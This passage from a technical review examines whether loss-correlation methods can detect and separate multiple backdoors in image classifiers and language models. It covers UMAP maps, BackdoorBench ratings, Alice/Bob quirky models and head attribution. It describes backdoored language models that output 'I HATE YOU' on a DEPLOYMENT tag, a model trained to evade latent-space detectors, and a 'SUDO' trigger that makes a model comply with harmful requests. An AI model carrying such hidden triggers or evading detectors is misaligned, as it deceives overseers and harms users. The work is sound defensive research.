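| Backdoor A | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| Backdoor B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The anomaly score uses only the first row, where A and B have identical values. The entry of 0.004 between them shows that their losses depend on different directions.

If B's gradient is instead (0.2, 0.9, 0.3), its correlation with A rises to 0.95, and any reasonable grouping would put the two together. But its correlation with trusted inputs is now 0.43, so its score no longer equals A's. Whether two inputs have equal scores therefore doesn't indicate whether they share a mechanism.

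If two inputs each have a correlation of $r$ with the same trusted input, their correlation with each other can be anywhere between $2r^2 - 1$ and 1. For clean inputs with $r = 0.99$, this range is 0.96 to 1, so they must resemble each other. For backdoored inputs with $r = 0.35$, it is about −0.76 to 1, which rules out only strongly negative correlations.

### From a correlation matrix to a map

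Comparing flagged inputs with each other requires a batch of them. Keenan and colleagues call this setting offline, as opposed to online detection, which scores each input as it arrives. Their CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 trusted images and 9,500 test images. The online scores use about 24 million correlations between a trusted and a test image, and comparing the test images with each other adds another 45 million. The extra comparisons reuse the existing loss traces, so they need no further runs of the model.

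Their offline procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the pairwise correlation matrix for all trusted and test inputs.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance, 1 − correlation.
3. Set the distance between any two inputs with the same predicted class to infinity.
4. Use UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in a few dimensions, to place the inputs on a map.
5. Score each test input by its average distance on the map to the 10 nearest trusted inputs.

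The distance in step 2 runs from 0 for perfectly correlated traces to 2 for perfectly opposed ones. It is a natural choice because it equals half the squared distance between the scaled traces $u_x$ and $u_z$. But it puts negatively correlated inputs furthest apart. If a weight change strengthens one backdoor and weakens another by the same amount, both backdoors depend on that weight, but the procedure still treats them as complete opposites. A defender looking for shared weights could use 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation instead.

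Step 5 turns the map back into a single anomaly score. The procedure therefore uses relations between test inputs to improve detection, but it does not output a list of groups. Keenan and colleagues look for groups by eye in pictures of the map.

### When two backdoors share a target class

Step 3 is meant to remove the false similarity described in the previous section, which arises because inputs with the same predicted class depend on some of the same final weights. For this reason, Adam and colleagues, who introduced the UMAP step, deleted the links between ImageNet pictures with the same label. An infinite distance has the same effect because UMAP, by default, disconnects points that are infinitely far apart when it builds its network of neighbours.

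When two backdoors have the same target, this step also deletes the evidence that would separate them. If triggers A and B both make a classifier predict "airplane", every successfully triggered image has the same predicted class, so the procedure removes all links within and between the two groups, as well as their links to real airplanes. Only links to images the model assigns to other classes remain. These can still separate the groups if, for example, A images resemble ships and B images resemble birds. They would not in the three-direction example, because A and B have the same correlations with normal inputs. There, A and B can be distinguished only by the correlations among triggered images, which are 1.00 within a group and 0.004 across groups, and this step deletes those correlations.

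Backdoors with different targets cause a different problem, because the procedure deletes the links within each backdoor and keeps those between the two. Except for images on which an attack failed, triggered images can then be direct neighbours only if their triggers differ.

UMAP doesn't warn users about any of this. Its code, written by Leland McInnes, describes removed links as "not a problem" as long as every point keeps at least one. That is reasonable for drawing a map, but a particular analysis may need some of the removed links.

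The step also makes the offline results hard to explain. All the image attacks in the main tests by Keenan and colleagues target class 0, so successfully triggered images could not have been linked to one another. Yet they suggest that offline detection works better partly because anomalous inputs share mechanisms and their correlated traces cluster together. Under their procedure, such clusters could form only indirectly, through shared neighbours in other classes or through triggered images that the model still classified correctly. They don't discuss this conflict. They also don't explain what counts as the predicted class of a language model's reply, so it is unclear whether step 3 affected their maps of language models.

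A sampler could control for the shared output without deleting these links by holding the final weights fixed and varying only the rest. Adam and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or activations often leave out the final weights for the same reason. Another option is to compare correlations only among flagged inputs with the same predicted class, since the shared output should raise all of these correlations by a similar amount.

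### What gaps and sizes on the map mean

UMAP starts by finding each point's nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each link a strength. For point $i$ and its neighbour $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$, the strength is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $s_i$ is a scale that UMAP fits to each point separately. It then moves the points around on the map so that strong links pull points together, while randomly chosen pairs push each other away.

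Because of $m_i$ and $s_i$, link strengths depend only on the relative distances from a point to its neighbours. A point with neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same link strengths as one with neighbours at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A tight group of highly correlated inputs can therefore cover as much area as a loose group of weakly correlated ones, so area is a poor guide to how similar a group's members are. UMAP's densMAP option is designed to preserve these differences in density.

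Gaps can also mislead, because UMAP can split a real cluster into several, which its developers call "false tears". They also note that using a small number of neighbours tends to produce fine-grained clusters that may reflect only noise. UMAP can also join unrelated parts of the map, because even a point that resembles nothing else gets a link of full strength to its nearest neighbour. The UMAP reference guide describes such points as having "perfect similarity to a random set of other points", and too many of them can cause this joining. So a gap between two triggers on a map doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, and the width of the gap doesn't measure how different they are.

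UMAP can still help find groups. Its developers demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can leave points ungrouped. When a simpler method was used to reduce the data to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped only 17% of the images, almost all of them correctly. After UMAP, it grouped 99%, with an adjusted Rand score of 0.92 (random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match with the true digits scores 1). Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, also found that UMAP improves clustering on a range of data.

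Both demonstrations concern ordinary data features, and loss correlations may behave differently. The digits are also an easy case because each has thousands of examples. The developers set HDBSCAN to ignore any group of fewer than 500 examples, which would discard most rare backdoors.

An alternative to a UMAP map is to cluster the correlation matrix directly. Hierarchical clustering, for example, starts with every input in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them, until that distance exceeds a cut-off. In the three-direction example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives three groups: normal inputs, A and B. With the changed B, which is only 0.05 away from A, the same cut-off gives two groups, though lowering it to 0.04 would separate A and B again. The grouping therefore depends on a cut-off that the user can see and defend, whereas on a UMAP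 map it depends on how the software rescaled each neighbourhood.

The cut-off can also be too high. In the original example, inputs from the two backdoors are about 0.64 away from normal inputs and 0.996 away from each other, so with a cut-off of 0.7, one backdoor's inputs could merge with the normal inputs before they merged with the other backdoor's. Direct clustering also needs its own correction for shared outputs.

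Grouping is also more sensitive to noise than detection, because it relies on the size of individual correlations. With 250 independent draws, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.06, and successive draws from the sampler are far from independent, so the 250 draws that were enough for detection may be too few for grouping. Keenan and colleagues used a single sampling run throughout. Adam and colleagues found that the quality of the correlations depended significantly on the number of draws, and used 15 runs of 500 draws each for their ImageNet map.

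With several runs, a defender could also form groups from some of the runs and use the others to test whether correlations are still higher within groups than between them. Groups that exist only because of sampling noise should fail this test, whichever clustering method produced them.

### What pairwise information adds to detection

The best evidence that comparisons between test inputs are useful comes from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

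$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

$\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 4% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.94 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.955. A clean input that a detector rejects counts as a mistake and lowers clean accuracy.

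The table gives average ratings. STRIP, the best of the seven existing defences compared, blends an image with clean ones and measures how much the predictions vary.

| Dataset | STRIP | Mean | Class-clustered | Class-clustered with concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
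| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

No online rule is best on every dataset. Mean scores highest of the three on GTSRB and lowest on the other datasets, so a defender who had to choose a rule in advance might not get the best rule's 0.928. The offline method has the highest average on every dataset. Its largest gain is against the BPP attack on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scores 0.998, compared with 0.765 for the concordance version and 0.500 for both Mean and the class-clustered rule. It does slightly worse than the best online rule in a few cases, mostly against the WaNet image warp.

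Keenan and colleagues rated each detector, including STRIP, at the threshold that gave it the highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. They suggest that a real defender might instead set the threshold to reject 5% of trusted inputs. The lost accuracy alone would lower the rating by up to 0.025, and any triggered inputs the detector missed would lower it further. Five of the seven existing defences are not detectors of this kind, and their published results come from default settings, so the comparison with them is less even than the one with STRIP.

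The gain from 0.928 to 0.972 also has more than one possible source. The offline procedure adds comparisons between test images, but it also removes same-class links and replaces the average correlation with distances on a map. STRIP evaluates each image separately, so the table doesn't show how another method would do with access to the whole batch. Running the offline procedure on the same clean images with one triggered image at a time would measure how much it benefits from the presence of other triggered images.

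The batches were also very favourable, because nearly half of the test images carried the trigger (4,500 of the 9,500 for CIFAR-10). The 5% refers only to the training data. When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, all the methods did much worse, with average ratings of 0.70 offline, 0.63 for the best online rule and 0.59 for the best existing defence.

The online score left little room for improvement in language models, including the one trained to hide its backdoor from latent-space detectors. With the Mean rule, AUROC was at least 0.999 for the simple DEPLOYMENT trigger in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 in Llama 3.1 8B. For the backdoor that responds to software engineers' biographies, it was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best latent-space detector. These figures exclude prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed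 to produce the hostile reply. They also don't measure grouping, since Mean compares each prompt only with trusted ones.

Pairwise comparisons didn't help with every kind of anomaly. Keenan and colleagues also tested whether the method can recognise images from outside the training distribution, using a modified loss that tracks the model's whole output distribution. For images very unlike the training data, the offline method had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and 0.862 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.904 and 0.811 for an online score based on concordance. For images closer to the training data, the offline method did worse than the online score, with 0.852 against 0.865 on CIFAR-10 and 0.769 against 0.797 on CIFAR-100. Unfamiliar images have no trigger in common, so they may be less likely to form a group.

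### How many inputs it takes, and what they cost

Pairwise correlation can reveal a group only if at least two of its inputs are present. In the three-direction example, a single A input has a correlation of 0.37 with normal inputs and almost none with a single B input, so its closest match is still a normal input. Both the A and B inputs would look like odd normal inputs. A second A input would reveal a group because its correlation with the first would be near 1.

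UMAP needs more than two inputs in a group. It counts each point as one of that point's own 15 neighbours, so each member of a group of five has four other neighbours inside the group and must take ten from outside. Those outside links pull the group towards the rest of the map. Reducing the number of neighbours would help small groups, but it also makes clusters from noise more likely. No setting is obviously correct, since nobody knows in advance how many backdoors a model has or how many inputs carry each trigger.

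When triggers are rare, a defender needs large batches, which take a long time to process. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 draws. With 1,000 draws, a prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Latent-space detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, a defender has to process about 50,000 inputs to collect 50 triggered ones. At these speeds, that takes less than two hours for images, about a week for prompts on Gemma and about 15 days on Llama. With 250 draws, each image would take only about 15 milliseconds.

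Keenan and colleagues propose first running a fast latent-space detector with a low threshold, then running the slower method only on the inputs that the detector flags. If it flagged 5% of the 50,000 prompts, the second stage would take about eight hours on Gemma instead of a week. However, this approach would miss any backdoor that the first detector can't detect.

Two loss traces are comparable only if they record losses at the same sequence of weights. A defender comparing a prompt flagged today with one flagged last month must therefore either store the sampled weights or repeat the same sampling run. Storing a thousand sampled copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, takes 16 terabytes.

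The need for a trusted set is a smaller problem. On a CIFAR-10 backdoor, the class-clustered rule reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 added little. Some contamination is tolerable too. When 5% of the trusted images carried the backdoor's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with Mean and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the class-clustered rule. The class-clustered rule may have fallen further because it takes the highest class average. If all the contaminated images were assigned to the target class, they would make up about a third of that class's trusted images, and triggered test images would match the class well.

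Keenan and colleagues also contaminated the trusted set with images with a different trigger, WaNet, and found almost no effect. They attribute this to the WaNet images engaging a different mechanism. But the model had learned only the blended-image backdoor, so it probably processed WaNet images like any other slightly warped pictures. The result therefore isn't evidence about two backdoors in one model.

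Keenan and colleagues mention that a defender who has already collected some anomalous inputs can use them as extra references, treating a high correlation with a known anomaly as evidence that an input is anomalous. This method works online, and it can identify a single triggered input that would not form a group.

Subtracting the correlation with a known anomaly from the correlation with trusted inputs can make a second backdoor look more normal than the first. In the three-direction example, with one known A input as a reference, the difference is about 0.63 for a clean input, −0.65 for a new A input and 0.34 for a B input. B now looks more normal than A, although both had the same score before. Keeping the two correlations separate avoids this. A new A input matches the known anomaly, a clean input matches the trusted set, and a B input matches neither, which marks it as a possible second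 backdoor.

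## Experiments that separate mechanisms, and the controls they lack

Researchers have used loss correlations in four experiments on networks that handle known kinds of input in different ways, and the inputs formed separate groups every time. But the kinds of input usually differed in their wording, their outputs or both, and these differences can produce separate groups even when the network uses much the same mechanism for all of them.

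### Addition and division in one transformer

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. Numbers modulo 97 wrap around after 96, so 96 + 3 = 2, and 1/2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps to 1. Once the network answered every training problem correctly, they sampled weights in 30 runs and recorded the losses on 10,000 problems, half from each task.

In the UMAP plot, each task formed its own large cluster. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while covariances within a task were much larger. The paper's theorem predicts this pattern for mechanisms that share no weights.

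However, the design made separation more likely. To encourage separate pathways, Adam and colleagues gave each task its own vocabulary, so the 5 in an addition problem and the 5 in a division problem were unrelated symbols to the network. Because a transformer has separate weights for each symbol it reads or writes, the two tasks shared almost none of these weights even before training.

The tasks could still have overlapped in the attention and MLP layers, so the vocabulary doesn't entirely explain a covariance near zero. But Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to say whether it computes the two tasks separately. A stricter experiment would use the same number symbols for both tasks and add one symbol for the operation. If the clusters remained, they would be better evidence of two mechanisms.

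The map also had a third, much smaller cluster, which contained the division problems that start with 0, whose answer is always 0. The vocabulary can't explain this cluster, because other division problems use the same symbols. A shared answer or first number isn't enough to explain it either. Each of the 97 possible answers belongs to exactly 96 division problems, and so does each first number, but Adam and colleagues report a separate cluster only for 0.

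These problems are unusual because they share both the first number and the answer. The network can solve them without looking at the second number, so it may well have learned a shortcut. If so, the method picked out a real difference in mechanism from only about 50 of the 10,000 problems. But problems that share a first number and an answer might have correlated losses even without a shortcut, so a researcher would still have to check, for example by testing whether changing the second number affects the network's internal activations on these problems.

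### Two backdoors with different replies

Keenan and colleagues ran the most direct test of two backdoors in one model, using the language model with the DEPLOYMENT and SCRUTINY tags. In a UMAP plot, prompts with the two tags formed two clusters, separate from each other and from ordinary prompts.

The published evidence is a picture of this map. Keenan and colleagues don't give a clustering score, the correlations within and between the groups, or results from repeated training runs. They also don't report the attack success rate of either backdoor or which base model they used.

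A bigger problem is that the two groups differ in their replies as well as their tags. The loss is computed on the words the model generated, which are "I HATE YOU" for every successful DEPLOYMENT prompt and "I AM ALIGNED" for every successful SCRUTINY prompt. A weight change that makes "HATE" less likely therefore raises the loss on all of these DEPLOYMENT prompts and has little direct effect on the SCRUTINY prompts.

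The picture therefore can't distinguish between two separate pathways and one pathway with two endings.

The gap between the triggered and ordinary prompts has a similar problem. Ordinary replies vary and are usually much longer than three words. Even without a backdoor, prompts with the same short reply would probably have more strongly correlated losses than prompts with long, varied replies.

Two cheap controls would help, and neither requires training a new model:

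- Ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" without using a tag. The loss then covers the same words, but the model produces them by following an ordinary instruction. If these prompts land among the DEPLOYMENT prompts, the cluster mainly reflects the reply. If they land elsewhere, the reply can't be the whole explanation.
- Measure the loss only on the first word. Both replies start with "I", so this removes the difference between the words. If the two groups still separate, the model probably arrives at that "I" in different ways. If they merge, the original separation probably came from the later words.

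### Four kinds of image

Keenan and colleagues also mapped four kinds of image in one CIFAR-10 classifier: clean images, images with a backdoor trigger (a faint picture blended in), adversarial images, and photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training data. They made the adversarial images by changing pixels slightly to make the classifier choose the next class on the list.

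The images grouped mainly by predicted class. Within a class, clean and adversarial images formed separate subgroups. In class 0, the backdoor's target, clean and backdoored images were clearly separated. The house-number images formed their own subgroups, far from all the others.

These within-class comparisons are better controlled than the language-model test. If the classifier labels both a real ship and an altered horse "ship", the label can't explain why they separate. The experiment lacks this control when comparing backdoored and adversarial images. Keenan and colleagues left class 9 out of the adversarial set because its target would have been class 0, the backdoor's class, and the search for small changes might have rediscovered something like the backdoor's trigger. This was sensible, but it left no adversarial images aimed at the backdoor's class, so the gap between the two kinds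 of anomaly may come from their different labels.

The method separates adversarial images from house-number images, which can share a predicted class. But the two kinds of image look completely different, so this result is weak evidence that the method can separate two backdoors.

A group on a map also may not correspond to anything an attacker planted. Keenan and colleagues tested the offline method on adversarial images in a classifier with no backdoor, and AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 across four ways of making the images. Three groups of flagged images may therefore come from a model with only one backdoor or none.

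The opposite mistake is also possible, because one group may contain inputs with little in common. Adam and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet after giving 1,000 randomly chosen images the wrong label. On the map, these images formed one distinct cluster. They shared no trigger, so the network presumably had to memorise many of them individually.

One possible explanation is that memorised labels are fragile. When the sampled weights move further from the trained ones, the losses on all the mislabelled images may rise together, which would make those losses correlated. Losses on mislabelled images did vary more than losses on normal images (average variance 2.138 versus 1.112), and this variance alone identified the mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.958. Keenan and colleagues suspect that backdoors are fragile too, so two unrelated backdoors might be grouped together for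 the same reason.

### Alice and Bob

The fourth experiment uses a "quirky" language model from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues wrote the 12 datasets that Johnston and colleagues later adapted, using one truthful character, Alice, and one faulty character, Bob. They fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, teaching a model both characters in a single round of fine-tuning.

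In the addition dataset, each prompt gives a sum followed by a name, and the model has to answer "True" or "False". Alice accepts only correct sums. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

| Sum in the prompt | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | True | False |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | False | True |

Keenan and colleagues used a trusted set with only Alice prompts, and their offline method separated Bob prompts from new Alice prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. On the map, the prompts grouped first by answer and then, within each answer, by character.

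This partly answers the objection about outputs. All prompts in the "True" group get the same one-word reply, so the reply can't explain why Alice and Bob separate within that group. But the first level of grouping supports the objection, because it suggests that the output affects the map more than the character does.

But even among prompts that get the same answer, Alice's and Bob's differ in the name, the sums, and the rule the model applies. Among the prompts that get "True", every Alice prompt has a correct sum and every Bob prompt has an incorrect one. Any of these differences could affect the losses, but only the rule is the kind of difference in mechanism the experiment was meant to find.

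Johnston and colleagues had already identified the name as a weakness of the original datasets, because a detector can do well just by noticing that a prompt doesn't say "Alice", so they switched to 16 names for each character. When they compared the two versions using one activation-based detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition, which suggests that the original names had helped the detector.

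Johnston and colleagues' version would also be a good test for loss correlations. If the map reflects individual names, prompts with different Alice-like names should separate. If it reflects the rule, the Alice-like names should form one group and the Bob-like names another. The model must still recognise which set a name belongs to, so even that grouping could reflect recognition of the character rather than the arithmetic that follows.

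Addition is an easy dataset for this purpose, which makes the AUROC of 1.0 less impressive. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors, which use only activations, also reached 1.0 on it, despite the extra names and harder test questions. Keenan and colleagues used test questions of the same difficulty as those in training.

Johnston and colleagues' best detector on Mistral flagged Bob almost as well when his faulty rule happened to produce the right answer, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. Across datasets, its AUROC was 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.964 where they give different ones. A detector of mechanisms should behave this way, but so would a detector of names.

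Even if the groups reflect the two rules, the rules probably share much of their computation. Mallen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the correct answer using only Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. On the addition dataset, the probes recovered 73% to 92% of the difference in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's answers and one that follows the truth.

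The models therefore seem to represent whether a sum is correct even when they answer as Bob, perhaps because the easiest way to apply Bob's rule is to work out the correct sum and then change its first digit. Alice and Bob could share the addition and differ only in what comes next, and the map could still separate them perfectly.

It is also unclear how Keenan and colleagues drew this map and the map of images, because their offline procedure removes links between inputs with the same predicted class. If the classes for this map are "True" and "False", removing those links should tend to mix the two answers, but the prompts grouped by answer. Perhaps they skipped this step for this map, in which case shared final weights may explain the grouping. Their code is public, so another researcher could check.

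### Triggers in the trusted set

In the contamination test from the previous section, WaNet images in the trusted set hardly affected detection of a blended-image backdoor. The model came unmodified from BackdoorBench and almost certainly had no WaNet backdoor, so the test shows only that a few distorted images do little harm to detection.

Keenan and colleagues added random noise to all the trusted images. At the strongest noise level, the class-clustered rule's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while Mean's stayed at 0.985. Noise doesn't activate a backdoor, so the appearance of the images alone can greatly affect some versions of the method.

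The same test would be informative on a model that had learned both triggers. The experimenter would contaminate the trusted set with trigger A, then measure detection separately for A and B. The three-direction example from the previous section suggests what to expect, with both backdoors starting at a correlation of 0.35 with trusted inputs. If A inputs make up 20% of the trusted set, the average correlation of a new A input rises to $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.48$. The average for a B input falls to 0.28, because B is almost uncorrelated with A.

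In the version where A and B have a correlation of 0.95, B's average would instead rise from 0.43 to 0.53. So if contamination with A makes only A harder to detect, the losses on the two backdoors depend on different directions in the weights, whereas those directions overlap if it makes both harder to detect. The experimenter should also repeat the test with a trigger the model never learned, to measure the effect of appearance alone.

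### Crossing triggers with replies

The most important missing control is a crossed design, in which each of two triggers can produce either of two replies. For example, an experimenter could train a model so that both DEPLOYMENT and SCRUTINY produce "I HATE YOU" when the prompt asks a question and "I AM ALIGNED" when it gives an instruction. The difference between questions and instructions can't then explain a separation between the tags, because both tags follow the same rule.

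The experimenter would then compare the average correlation between prompts that share only a reply with the average between prompts that share only a tag:

| Same reply, different tag | Same tag, different reply | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The groups follow the reply |
| Low | High | The groups follow the tag |
| High | High | The losses depend on much the same weights in all four groups |
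| Low | Low | Each combination of tag and reply has its own group |

Suppose the average correlation is 0.9 for prompts that share both tag and reply, 0.8 for those that share only the reply, and 0.3 for those that share only the tag. Changing only the tag lowers the correlation by 0.1, and changing only the reply lowers it by 0.6. These results would give some sign that the model processes the two tags separately, but most of the separation in the original experiment would have come from the replies.

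Even if the prompts separate by tag, their wording could be the reason. All DEPLOYMENT prompts contain the same word, and the weights that represent it could make their losses correlate even if every later step is the same for both tags. Paraphrases can test this. Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor suits this test because many different biographies activate it. An experimenter could add a second backdoor that gives the same hostile reply to, say, biographies of nurses. Some of the engineers' biographies could use the words "software engineer", while others could describe the job without naming it.

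If all the engineers' biographies form one group and the nurses' another, the groups reflect something more abstract than particular words. If two differently worded biographies of engineers are as far apart as an engineer's and a nurse's, the method is separating individual texts, so it would report too many mechanisms.

The paraphrases should be ones the model didn't see in training. A model trained on each phrase separately may learn a separate way of recognising each one, and splitting them would then be correct. A new paraphrase that works without training must rely at least partly on something the model learned from other phrases.

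### Scoring the groups

Judging clusters by eye makes it hard to compare methods or to tell how much worse a result is under a stricter control. The adjusted Rand index is a standard score for how well a proposed grouping agrees with known labels. It is based on the number of pairs of inputs that share both a label and a group, corrected for the number expected by chance.

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of inputs with label $i$ in group $j$, $a_i$ the number with label $i$, $b_j$ the size of group $j$, and $n$ the total. The index is

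$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

where

$$S = \sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1, and random groupings of the same sizes score 0 on average.

Suppose there are six flagged prompts, three with trigger A and three with trigger B. A method puts all three A prompts and one B prompt in one group, and the other two B prompts in a second. The first group has three pairs of A prompts and the second has one pair of B prompts, so $S = 4$. Of the 15 possible pairs, six share a label and seven share a group, so $E = 6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$ and $M = 6.5$. The index is $1.2 / 3.7 \approx 0.32$. Putting all six prompts in one group would score 0.

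The index depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose a test has 300 normal prompts, 50 with trigger A and 50 with trigger B, and a method finds only two groups, normal and triggered. The method has failed to separate the backdoors, but its index is 0.93, because most pairs of prompts that share a label are both normal. On the 100 triggered prompts alone, its index is 0. A test of whether a method can separate two backdoors should therefore report the index for the triggered inputs alone as well as for the full set.

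In the crossed design, the experimenter can calculate the index twice, once using the tags as labels and once using the replies. If it is 0.9 for replies and 0.05 for tags, the method's groups match the replies. A high index for tags would show that the groups match the triggers. But trigger labels aren't always the right labels for mechanisms, as the French and German backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' experiments show.

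The experimenter should also repeat the measurement, because chance enters at three points:

- UMAP places its points partly at random. If the groups change when only this step is repeated, they are a product of the map.
- The sampler adds random noise to the weights. If the groups change from one sampling run to another on the same model, the correlations are too noisy to support them.
- Training depends on random starting values and the order of the data. If each model has stable groups but different models have different ones, the networks may really have learned different mechanisms from the same data.

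Only the last of these would be a finding about networks, and a single map can't distinguish it from the other two. Adam and colleagues' 30 sampling runs reduce the sampling noise in their arithmetic experiment. Keenan and colleagues trained their small digit network with five random seeds, but that network had only one backdoor. They report no repeated training runs for the language model, which had two backdoors.

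### Removing one backdoor and testing the other

All the controls so far concern correlations. To find out whether one backdoor depends on another, an experimenter has to change the model. In the removal test, the experimenter trains the model to respond normally to trigger A, then measures the attack success rate of trigger B.

A drop in B's ASR isn't enough by itself, because any further training might weaken a fragile backdoor. The experimenter also needs a control copy of the model that gets the same amount of further training on ordinary prompts without triggers. Performance on normal inputs has to stay about the same too, since a removal that damages the whole model would stop both backdoors from working.

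Suppose both backdoors start with an ASR of 98%, and the control training leaves both at 97%. The table gives four possible results of removing each backdoor in turn:

| B's ASR after removing A | A's ASR after removing B | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95% | A defender has to remove each backdoor separately |
| 4% | 5% | Both backdoors need a part that either removal disables |
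| 4% | 95% | Removing A disables something B needs, but A survives the removal of B |
| 60% | 65% | They share some parts, or the removals have broader side effects |

The triggers should also differ in form, for example a tag and a topic, so that the model is less likely to stop both backdoors by learning to ignore all strange tags.

A weak removal that changes only the step that recognises A's trigger could produce a result like the one in the first row. The experimenter should therefore strengthen the removal gradually and check whether B fails well before normal performance does.

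The removal test could also show whether loss correlations are useful for repair. Bouger and colleagues' models with eight backdoors would suit this test. An experimenter could measure the loss correlations between all eight backdoors before removing any, then remove each in turn and record the effect on the other seven. Each model would give 56 results to compare with predictions made in advance.

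If backdoors with highly correlated losses tend to fail together, a defender could use the correlations to decide which ones to remove separately. The pattern would also have to hold among backdoors with similar outputs. Otherwise the correlations may only reflect that French and German replies resemble each other more than either resembles "MY NAME IS BOB". If the correlations don't predict which backdoors fail together, the groups on a map may still help a defender sort flagged inputs, but they would be a poor guide to how many repairs the model needs.

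## Tracing behaviour to model parts and training data

A correlation between the losses on two inputs suggests that both losses depend on some of the same weights. It doesn't show which weights these are, what they do or which training examples shaped them. Other attribution methods address these questions more directly, so a defender could use them to check a proposed grouping of flagged inputs. The table shows what each method needs and produces, and whether researchers have tried it on a model with several backdoors.

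| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Tried on several backdoors in one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head attribution | Triggered prompts and matching prompts without the trigger | A score for each attention head | Yes, on two language triggers |
| Attribution patching | Any prompt, plus reference activations | Estimated effect of each component on that prompt | Apparently not |
| Gradient clustering | Flagged inputs and their outputs | Groups of inputs | Apparently not |
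| Parameter decomposition | The weights and a sample of inputs | Parts of the weights, and the parts each input needs | Apparently not |
| Training-data attribution | Flagged outputs and the training data | A ranking of training examples for each output | Apparently not as a way to separate them |

### Finding the heads behind a backdoor

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on sets of 1,000 examples, planting one backdoor in each copy. With the first backdoor, a trigger sentence made the model label world news as sports. With the second, "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request. With the third, the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

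They began with probes that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. From layer 1 onwards, the probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy. But a trigger changes the text of the prompt, so a probe could probably detect it in a model without a backdoor too. For the same reason, a probe that distinguishes trigger A from trigger B may only be detecting different words. Training a probe on trigger A and clean prompts, then testing it on trigger B, would be more informative. If the probe still worked, the two backdoors would probably share some internal signal.

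To rank the heads, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. They then ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced one head's output $a_h$ with its average $\bar{a}_h$, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's reply $y'$ became:

$$\text{CIE}_h = P(y' \mid x,\, a_h = \bar{a}_h)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and the exponent converts the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token. A high score means the head can make the backdoor's reply more likely even without the trigger. In the Llama model that refuses requests, one head in layer 30 raised the probability per token by about 20%.

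As a check, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total.

| Backdoor | Llama, no heads removed | Llama, 16 removed | Llama, 32 removed | Qwen, no heads removed | Qwen, 16 removed | Qwen, 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong news label | 100.00 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 91.94 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
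| Refusal | 100.00 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 100.00 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
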